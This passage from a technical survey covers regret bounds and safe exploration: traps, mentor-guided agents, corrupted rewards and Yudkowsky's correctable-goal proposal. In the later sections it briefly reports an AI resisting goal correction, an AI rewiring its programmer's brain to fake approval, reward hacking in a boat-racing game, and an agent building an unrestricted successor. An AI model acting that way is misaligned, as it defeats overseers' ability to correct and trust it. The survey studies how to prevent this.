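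Liu and colleagues propose a comparator who can also respond to the opponent, so that tit-for-tat can serve as the designer's policy. They prove that sublinear regret is then impossible unless the comparator's strategy changes slowly and both the comparator and the opponents have imperfect memories. Limiting everyone's memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because players can pass information forward through their own moves. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round remembers just that round, but never cooperates again after one defection. Holding each choice for a block of rounds would not help.

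## What if some failures cannot be undone?

Before round 1, an agent must go through one of two doors that look the same. A fair coin decides which door hides a trap, a state from which no later action can restore good performance. The agent fails in every round if it enters the trap and never fails otherwise. Whatever the agent does, it fails T/2 times on average over T rounds, while a designer who knew where the trap was would never fail.

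In the earlier coin-flip game the expected regret was also T/2, but only against a designer with full foresight. Here the agent has linear regret even against the fixed-design designer, because taking the safe door is a single fixed design. The agent learns which door was safe only after going through one, when it can no longer use the information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

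Inside the trap every design fails, so ordinary regret misses the damage and we again need policy regret.

### The way back

If the agent could return from the wrong door in D rounds, its mistake would add only about D failures. This idea underlies regret bounds for Markov decision processes, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The diameter D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route.

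In 2010, Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer gave an algorithm for an unknown process with S states, A actions and diameter D. Its regret over T rounds is at most of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it treats the unknown parts of the process as being as good as the evidence allows, and so tries them. Each time a part turns out to be worse, the algorithm loses about D rounds at most. With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound on regret is about 0.4 per round over a million rounds and 0.04 over a hundred million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

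A trap makes the diameter D infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. A better algorithm would not help much, because Jaksch and colleagues also proved that regret is at least of order √(DSAT) in the worst case. In the same example with a million rounds, this lower bound reaches the length of the run when D is about 12,500, so a way back that takes that long is about as bad as no way back.

An infinite diameter can be harmless. A machine that can never return to its factory-new state has one, even if it works just as well as it ages. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) mentions bounds that instead use the bias span, which reflects how much reward a mistake can lose rather than how long recovery takes.

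Other researchers divide the run into episodes and return the agent to the start after each one. As Kosoy points out, algorithms with sublinear regret over these episodes tend to enter every trap they encounter, because the reset undoes the damage. That behavior is fine in a simulator but not in a spacecraft or a surgical robot.

### Exploring until something breaks

Sublinear regret may be too strict a standard, since a single irreversible mistake can make it impossible to meet, however well the agent acts afterward. Asymptotic optimality is weaker, requiring only that the agent's expected future reward eventually approach the best achievable from its current situation. An agent in a trap can meet this standard because nothing better is achievable there.

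Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this standard is dangerous. An agent that meets it in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent has pressed a certain button twice and never presses it again. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, a third press would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would see the same things there as in its actual environment, so it would never make that press or get the reward. It would therefore not be optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works after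 any number of presses, and for any computable sequence of actions that the agent keeps having the chance to carry out, so the agent must carry out each such sequence infinitely often.

One of those sequences may destroy the agent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. The proof assumes that rewards in the real environment do not stay close to their maximum forever, since an agent with near-perfect rewards would have no reason to look for better ones.

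The theorem does not specify when the destruction happens, and "incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases. If someone fences off the only cliff, the agent can no longer fall, but it has lost little. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it had no way to destroy itself. They note that even a pen can be enough, as staff at mental hospitals know.

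A more important limit is that the agent must take every computable environment seriously. If designers gave it enough prior knowledge to rule out a button that brings paradise on the third press, it could leave the button alone. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

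### Stopping early and staying away

One way to avoid this result is to stop requiring the agent to be optimal in every environment. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring when further tests no longer seem worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this round never comes. The agent discounts future rewards by 10% per round.

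At the start, testing the uncertain action is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never testing it. If the agent tests it in round 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will never yield one rises to 102/103. Another test is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action would have yielded rewards from round 101 onwards.

An agent that explores less can still be unsafe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's initial beliefs determine whether it avoids traps or enters them.

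If the agent has a safe option, it can be cautious instead. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that sees a situation in each round and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive in the most familiar situation and changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

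The agent needs to be cautious, because an agent that always follows the policy in round 1 can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution is not always sufficient. Suppose L is 1, the run has 10,000 rounds, and every situation is 10,000 units from the familiar one. The policy might earn 1 in every round, or it might lose about 10,000 in a single round. The agent can find out which is true only by risking that loss, and if it never tries the policy, it may miss a total reward of 10,000.

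In less extreme cases, Liaw and Plaut's agent follows the policy only within a distance of ln T from the familiar situation. It divides this region into small cubes and abandons a cube once the results there are clearly bad. Its regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of situations, because situations outside the region become rarer as T grows. But the guarantee is weak. Even if a single number describes each situation, the regret bound for a million rounds exceeds a million, ignoring constants. The guarantee also doesn't cover the two doors. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any single mistake in their model becomes tolerable in a long enough run, whereas the loss from a trap grows with the length of the run.

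Some agents can rehearse an action where it does no harm, such as in a simulator, but they give up that round's reward. Ordinary bandit algorithms still work badly, because their regret bounds grow in proportion to the largest possible loss, and a catastrophe may count 10²⁰ times as much as an ordinary failure. The agent can instead rehearse more often when the estimated risk is higher, and always rehearse when the expected loss exceeds a cap. Over T rounds, its regret and its number of rehearsals can then both be of order T^(5/6), however bad the catastrophe. But the agent needs at least one design that carries no risk, and its risk estimates must never be too low or, in total, much too high. Such estimates contain much of what a designer with foresight would know.

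### Asking someone who knows

The agent can solve the two-door problem with one question if it can ask someone who knows which door is safe. Researchers call this person, or trusted program, a mentor or advisor. A mentor needs much less foresight than the designers in earlier sections, because it only has to know what to do in the situations that arise, not list every failure in advance. Kosoy argues that mentors are an attractive way to pass on human knowledge, which is often too complex and intuitive to write down as a specification.

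Researchers also usually measure regret against the mentor instead of a designer who foresaw everything. This makes low regret easier to achieve but less valuable. If the mentor picks the safe door 90% of the time, an agent that always follows the mentor's advice has no regret against the mentor. But over T rounds it still fails T/10 times on average, while the designer never fails. The agent could also match the mentor by asking in every round, so researchers usually require the number of questions, like the regret, to grow sublinearly in T.

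*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets a stricter goal than sublinear regret. In its model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in its round, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. If the mentor's chance is 1 in every round and the agent's is 0.999, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds and a 0.005% chance for 10,000.

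A small average risk is therefore not enough, and Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as T grows. Since total risk can only grow during a run, an agent that expects a longer run has to be more careful from the start.

The agent never observes the chances of avoiding catastrophe, only what the mentor does when asked. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation so that the agent can apply what it learns to other situations. Under this assumption, if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

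Even with this assumption, they prove that the worst-case regret of any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions approaches 1. An agent with a perfectly safe mentor must still either keep asking questions in a substantial share of rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

An example with a million rounds shows why. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and L is 1. The adversary divides this range into 10,000 sections and tosses a coin in each to decide which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action's risk of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. It chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 0.001%.

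### When to ask

The agent fails in this example because the mentor's choices follow no pattern across sections. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is always right.

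The other condition limits both the class and the adversary. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which some policy in the class matches any assignment of two actions to those situations. The adversary may choose only a spread-out distribution from which each situation is drawn. For example, if a mentor takes one action below some cut-off and another above it, the class of possible policies has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. In the example with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it keeps growing as the adversary adds sections for longer runs.

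The algorithm runs a version of exponential weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class. In a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, it asks the mentor and uses the answers to update the weights. In the other rounds, it uses the weights to propose an action. The agent then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

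These rules limit both the number of mistakes and the harm each can do. Suppose again that a single number describes each situation, L is 1 and the run lasts a million rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent asks at random in a tenth of the rounds and makes about 100 mistakes. It acts alone only when a suitable past situation is within 0.0001, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and the total added risk is about 1%.

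The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With ten numbers and a million rounds, the agent asks in about 72% of the rounds and still has an added risk of about 50%.

### Doing well in a world with traps

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to rewards in Markov decision processes with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many states. The mentor and the agent start in the same state and then move through the states separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent falls into Hell, the agent's regret includes the reward it loses in every later round.

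The agent again asks the mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar, and the analysis compares the agent's path with the mentor's. Each time the agent acts differently from the mentor, the probabilities of the next states shift slightly. Local generalisation limits each shift to L times the distance from a similar past situation. If the shifts add up to at most Δ over the run, we can match the two paths so that they separate with probability at most Δ. After they separate, the agent loses at most 1 per round, so its regret over T rounds is at most about ΔT. Since Δ shrinks as T grows, the regret is sublinear.

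Over T rounds, with each state described by n numbers, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. The agent in this model never sees its rewards, so it cannot learn to do better than the mentor.

The result also depends on measuring similarity correctly. Suppose the cancer risk from a spot on an X-ray rises abruptly above 3 mm. An agent that treats spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly identical will not ask about the larger one. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

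### An advisor who is safe but often wrong

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning still compares the agent with an optimal policy for the true environment. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that damages long-term prospects, and must take a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability. If no action leads to a trap, even an advisor who acts at random qualifies. An agent that always delegated to this random advisor would do badly, so the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor.

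The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates the choice, watches what the advisor does and updates its beliefs. It also discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

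In the two-door example, the agent has two hypotheses about where the trap is, and under each the advisor would take only the safe door. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor once. It sees the advisor take the left door and discards the hypothesis that the trap is on the left.

Kosoy discounts future rewards, so the effective length of the run is a horizon h. The bound on the agent's total regret is of order h^(3/4), and the bound on the number of delegations is of order h^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. But the constants are large, because both bounds grow faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who picks the best action a tenth of the time, the regret bound is useful only for horizons above 32 million, even if we set the unspecified constant to 1.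 The analysis also assumes that the true environment is among the N hypotheses and that there are finitely many states.

### Fear of the unfamiliar

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which can learn in any computable environment. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that its probability of deferring approaches zero, and that its expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

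Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden rewards and traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is safe, but it can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs, and the researchers offer no guarantee against this.

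Ebtekar and Cohen address this weakness with their Golden Handcuffs agent. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore sees much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of receiving −L at every step from now on is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, but less and less often, to learn from what the mentors do.

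Ebtekar and Cohen prove that when L is large enough, the agent acting on its own is never the first to cause a given simple event. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it from the agent's history. Such a program can detect the first time the event happens, and the agent's initial beliefs include environments in which rewards become −L at that moment. The simpler the event, the more weight these environments have. The agent therefore avoids the event unless a mentor has already caused it.

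Protecting against more complicated events requires a larger L, which doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event. Twenty extra bits multiply L by about a million, and since the performance bound contains L², they multiply its main terms by about a trillion. The agent still falls clearly behind its best mentor in only a sublinear number of rounds, on the order of T^(2/3). But this comparison starts from the agent's own history in each round. If the agent were already in a trap, the mentor would do no better from there, so this result alone would not protect the agent from entering one. The safety theorem provides that protection, but only if the mentors themselves avoid the trap.

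No computer can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover all computable environments. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may avoid achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might create a successor without its own restrictions, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

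## What if the agent cannot see or explain its failures?

In most of the models so far, the agent at least learns how much loss its own action caused. A real agent may not, because a repair can look successful but leave the fault in place, or a broken sensor can indicate that nothing is wrong.

### When the signal hides the loss

In *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018) use a spam filter as an example. The filter labels each message as spam or not spam, and a wrong label has a loss of 1. It can also answer "don't know", for a loss of c, and it receives the message's true label only when it gives that answer.

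| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Don't know" | c | c | 1 | 2 |

The filter has this table in advance, but during the run it receives only the signals. Theorists call such problems partial monitoring. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) points out that bandit feedback and full feedback are special cases of partial monitoring.

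Suppose the filter has only the first two actions, so the signal is always 1. It then behaves the same way, on average, in a run of only spam as in a run of only ordinary mail. Each label is wrong in exactly one of those runs, so the filter's expected errors in the two runs add up to T, and in at least one run it makes T/2 or more. The best fixed label for that run makes no errors, so the filter's regret grows linearly with T, whatever algorithm it uses.

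The third action changes this, and its price determines by how much.

| Price of "don't know" | Type of game | Best achievable regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trivial | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 1/2 | Easy | √T |
| Above 1/2 | Hard | T^(2/3) |
| Action not available | Hopeless | T |

If c is above 1/2, "don't know" is never the best fixed action, because one of the two labels is wrong at most half the time. The filter says "don't know" only to learn what share of the messages is spam. After asking n times, it can estimate that share to within about 1/√n. If it then chooses the wrong label, it makes at most about T/√n extra errors over T messages, and the questions themselves add about n to the total. This total is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), or 10,000 questions for a million messages.

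If c is below 1/2, "don't know" is the best action whenever the share of spam lies between c and 1 − c. The filter needs a precise estimate of that share only near those two limits, where asking is almost as good as labelling. Learning therefore adds very little loss, and regret falls to about √T, or 1,000 for a million messages, ignoring constants.

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of these four types. Two actions are neighbours if each is best for some mixtures of outcomes and those mixtures share a border. A game without neighbours has one action that is always best, so regret is zero. Otherwise, the agent has to be able to estimate the difference in loss between neighbours. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, there are numbers v(k, s) for each action k and signal s such that, for every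 outcome i,

Σ v(k, signal that k gives under i) = (loss of a under i) − (loss of b under i),

where the sum runs over all actions k. Games that fail this condition are the hopeless ones.

In the filter, the loss of "spam" minus the loss of "not spam" is −1 for a spam message and 1 for an ordinary one. We can set v to −1 for asking and getting signal 1, to 1 for asking and getting signal 2, and to 0 for everything else. If the filter asks in a small random share of rounds, it can divide these values by that share, as EXP3 does with its losses, to get an estimate that is right on average. Without "don't know", every action gives the same signal for both outcomes, so no choice of v can make the sum −1 for spam and 1 for ordinary messages.

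Easy games satisfy a stricter condition, local observability, which allows v to be nonzero only for a, b and any action that is as good as both wherever a and b tie for best. In a hard game, the agent has to learn from an action that is clearly worse.

According to *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012), Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that regret is linear without global observability. Later researchers classified most of the other games. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification by adding games with an action that can tie for best but is never the only best one, such as "don't know" when its loss is exactly 1/2. The same conditions determine the regret rates when losses and signals depend linearly on unknown quantities. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) shows this for random outcomes, and *Instance-Dependent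 Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) shows it for adversarial ones.

A designer can turn an agent's linear regret into sublinear regret by giving it one reliable inspection, even if each use is penalized as heavily as a failure. But the agent must know what each signal means, and the signal must be accurate.

### When the signal is wrong

A reinforcement learning agent in a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats this as one case of a general problem. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, but its regret is based on the true reward.

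They also imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These readings may be right, or the true rewards may be reversed. If the robot spends a share x of its time in the shower, its regret is (1 − x)T in the first case and xT in the second. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them must be T/2 or more.

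Everitt and colleagues prove in their general no-free-lunch theorem that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof uses the same trick, replacing every true reward r with 1 − r and changing the corruption so that the agent sees exactly what it saw before.

To limit the corruption, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, meaning their rewards are known to be correct, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. They simplify the problem further by assuming that there are no traps, that the agent can stay in any state, and that high rewards are common.

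Even then, two idealised Bayesian agents can do almost as badly as possible. One maximises the observed reward, while the other tries to maximise the true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence about it. With ten risky states, both can have a regret of 0.9 per round.

After visiting every state, the second agent settles on one, and nothing it observes afterwards can change that choice. But in one possible environment, the chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Two corrupt states are enough to create this environment. This is a worst case, and an agent that correctly believes such environments are rare would seldom meet one. Still, it shows that treating the reward as evidence does not protect the agent if all the evidence about a state comes from that state.

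### Second opinions and random choices

Learning becomes possible again if the agent can get information about a state without being in it. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards, and have sublinear regret, if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q states, the majority of reports is right because at most q are wrong.

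Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent is told in both that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. It can believe this, because if either reward were different, both states would have to be corrupt. An ordinary agent, which learns a state's reward only while in that state, would see the same two numbers but couldn't rule out true rewards of 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With only two reports of each reward, the first agent can be sure only if they agree. To be sure when reports conflict, it needs three.

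The proof's bound on learning time is finite but enormous because the agent explores at random. For 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ rounds. A better exploration method could presumably be much faster.

More seriously, the errors must depend on where the agent is, not on what people tell it. If everyone it asks shares a misconception, the majority is wrong. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that an agent can also learn corrupt rewards by watching an expert whose behaviour is not fully rational.

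If the agent has no second source of information, it can limit the damage by being less selective. A quantilising agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward reaches some threshold. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and, for every threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward of δ or more. The best threshold is then 0.968, and about 32 states reach it. The agent has about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt state, and its average true reward is at least about 0.94. Choosing randomly among actions instead of states would not work as well, because many actions may lead to the same corrupt state.

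A regret of 0.06 per round is far better than 0.9, but total regret still grows linearly. The method also depends on high rewards being common. If only one state has a high true reward, a single corrupt state can do far more harm.

### Goals as evidence

Long before these theorems, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent AI, that an AI should treat the goals it receives as fallible evidence of what its programmers intended. An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. If it has three goals and the programmers want to remove one, it refuses because it predicts that accepting the change will fulfil only two of its current goals, while refusing will fulfil all three.

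Yudkowsky's alternative, external reference semantics, treats the AI's goals as hypotheses about something outside the AI that the programmers know more about. In his example, the AI is 90% sure that an action is friendly. It expects the programmers to call the action friendly 80% of the time if it is, and 1% of the time if it is not. If they call it friendly, the AI's confidence rises to 99.86%. If they call it unfriendly, the probability that it is unfriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. This gives the AI a reason to remain correctable, because preventing the programmers from correcting it would deprive it of information about its real goal.

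The proposal also covers mistakes in the AI's design. Yudkowsky compares them to typos. Someone who means to type "friendly" but gets a q after the r deletes the q. An AI that understood its code as the product of its programmers' intentions could fix errors in that code in the same way. Its designers would need very little foresight, since the AI would correct their mistakes as well as its own.

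*Creating Friendly AI* contains no theorem, and the second of Everitt and colleagues' Bayesian agents shows why one is necessary. That agent also treats what it receives as evidence of something else, and it can still have nearly maximal regret. Yudkowsky recognised part of the problem, which is that all the programmers' statements come from one source, and programmers who were deluded about everything might say exactly the same things. An AI that initially gave this possibility a 1% probability would still give it 1% after a thousand reassurances.

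Turning the proposal into a guarantee would first require a precise definition of what the programmers intended, so that every action has a definite loss and we can calculate regret against a designer who knew the intended goal. The AI's hypotheses would have to include the true intention and a correct account of how the programmers' statements depend on it. Any two intentions that call for different actions would also have to produce different evidence eventually, as global observability requires. This requires a limit on errors in the evidence, for example by having some statements known to be reliable, or more than 2q sources of which at most q can be wrong.

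The AI must also be unable to manufacture the evidence. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, an AI whose goal is to satisfy its programmer decides to rewire the programmer's brain. Finally, the mistakes it makes before it is corrected must be reversible. In another dialogue, the AI readily accepts a correction, but by then it has turned the American Midwest into copies of the programmer.

Yudkowsky discusses several of these conditions informally and suggests safeguards, such as checking with the programmers before drastic actions. His institute's later *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* still lists three "formidable challenges", one of which is getting an agent to cooperate with its programmers as they improve its design.

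### When every hypothesis is wrong

Much of learning theory assumes realizability, meaning that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that this is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. An exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and working out its consequences would take far more computation than the agent can do.

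We can see what a wrong model costs in linear bandits. Here each design has d known features, such as its size or running time, and the agent assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Trying a few designs then tells the agent about all the others, so the regret can be of order d√T even with a million designs. If the weighted sum is wrong by up to ε for each design, the best achievable bound in several versions of the problem is of order

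d√T + ε√d × T.

The second term grows linearly with the number of rounds, and *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) cites a proof that a term of order εT is unavoidable in one such version. With 9 features and an error of 0.01, the two terms are 900 and 300 after 10,000 rounds, and 9,000 and 30,000 after a million, ignoring constants. By then, more experience doesn't help much because the agent has already learned almost everything its model can express.

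A single badly modelled design can keep an algorithm from finding the best one. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) considers any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, whenever the model is right. If the model is right and there are about √T designs, the algorithm can try some of the inferior ones only a few times while keeping its regret that low. If one of these neglected designs instead had a high enough reward to be the best, the algorithm would still hardly ever try it, and so would keep missing the best design for the rest of the run.

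The agent could protect itself from the model's errors by ignoring the features and learning about each design separately, but it would then lose the advantage of having a model. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that sometimes it has no better option. Let Δ be the difference in reward between the best design and the next best, and let d be the number of features. If the model's error is larger than about Δ/√d, there are problems where regret grows by about Δ per round until the number of rounds is comparable to the number of designs.

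Knowing that its model is wrong does not help an agent much. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds that the agent is effectively no better off than with no model unless there is a limit on how wrong the model is.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of what happens. Kosoy described it on AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, as a framework for handling non-realizability in reinforcement learning.

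Suppose an agent chooses between designs A and B, and how well they work depends partly on what people do. An ordinary hypothesis gives each design a definite probability of working. An imprecise hypothesis can give only a minimum probability, such as 70% for A and 40% for B. The actual probabilities can change from round to round and can depend on what the agent does, as long as they stay within these limits. Formally, each action has a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

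The comparator is then the best guaranteed reward. For each action, we find the lowest expected reward the hypothesis allows, and then we choose the action for which this is highest. The regret is

T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (agent's expected total reward),

in the worst environment consistent with the hypothesis. In the example the guaranteed reward is 0.7, from design A. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the same set-up as a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary picks the outcome's distribution from the permitted set.

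This comparator can be much weaker than the fixed-design designer. If B in fact always works, the best fixed design never fails, but an agent that stays with A fails in 30% of rounds and still has no regret under this hypothesis. The gap is smaller if the agent has other hypotheses. Several imprecise hypotheses can be true at once, and low regret on all of them means doing about as well as the most optimistic true one guarantees. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that B works at least 95% of the time, and this is true, its average reward must approach at least 0.95.

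Appel and Kosoy chose this standard partly because the usual one, the best policy in hindsight, is too demanding. When the environment can react within each episode, regret against that policy can grow exponentially with the episode's length.

### What the bounds look like

Their upper bound has the form

regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

D(ε) is a version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced for ordinary hypotheses. It roughly measures how much regret the agent may have to accept in a round where it learns almost nothing, and ε sets the threshold for "almost nothing". If the coefficient is small, then in every round the agent either does fairly well or learns something useful. β limits the total error of the agent's predictions, α limits how far they overestimate its rewards in total, and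 δ is the probability that either limit fails.

The overestimation term has no counterpart for ordinary hypotheses, where accurate predictions cannot be too optimistic. But here, if a hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the real reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high.

Appel and Kosoy make the predictions with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that bets against the market's prediction when it conflicts with the hypothesis, and another bettor always bets that the predicted reward is too high. The algorithm sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant whatever happens. No bettor can reliably profit for long, because it would eventually need more money than the market contains. The predictions therefore cannot keep contradicting a true hypothesis or keep overestimating the reward.

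For N hypotheses, β is ln(2N/δ) and α is of order √T. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, δ is 1/√T and D(ε) equals ε. The bound is then about 1,370 for 10,000 rounds (0.14 per round) and about 15,000 for a million rounds (0.015 per round).

Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, where the environment may choose each next state from a permitted set. Their bound on regret over T episodes grows like H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and rewards that total at most 1 per episode, the new bound becomes useful only after about 3.2 million episodes, even ignoring constants.

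The upper and lower bounds do not match. For example, if D(ε) shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like √T. Together they still determine which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn at all. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no agent can keep its regret to order T^q for any q below 1.

The approach weakens the realizability assumption but does not remove it, because at least one hypothesis must still be true. An agent could include the hypothesis that anything may happen, which cannot be false, but its best guaranteed reward would then usually be close to zero. The designer therefore has to choose how specific to make the hypotheses. If the hypothesis is only that A works at least half the time, it is more likely to be true, but the agent's guaranteed reward falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

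The algorithm for episodes is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T. And the agent must be able to calculate its true reward from its actions and observations. The spam filter can't do that when it labels a message, and neither can the robot in the shower.

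## How much foresight is enough?

A designer who cannot foresee every failure may still know roughly how often a fault will return or how likely each disturbance is. An agent with even part of this knowledge can sometimes get much closer to the performance achievable with full foresight. Spare capacity can also help, and it requires no knowledge of the future.

### A forecast that may be wrong

Suppose again that an agent can patch a recurring fault with 1 unit of effort each time or redesign the faulty part with B = 10 units. Without a forecast, the best ratio a deterministic agent can guarantee is 1.9. An agent with a forecast of how often the fault will occur can redesign at once if the forecast is 10 or more, and otherwise patch every time. It then matches the designer whenever the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 5 and the fault occurs 1,000 times, the agent uses 1,000 units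 of effort and the designer uses 10.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) uses two numbers to describe such an agent. Consistency is the agent's competitive ratio when the forecast is right, and robustness is its worst ratio over all forecasts. The agent that always obeys the forecast has a consistency of 1 and no finite robustness.

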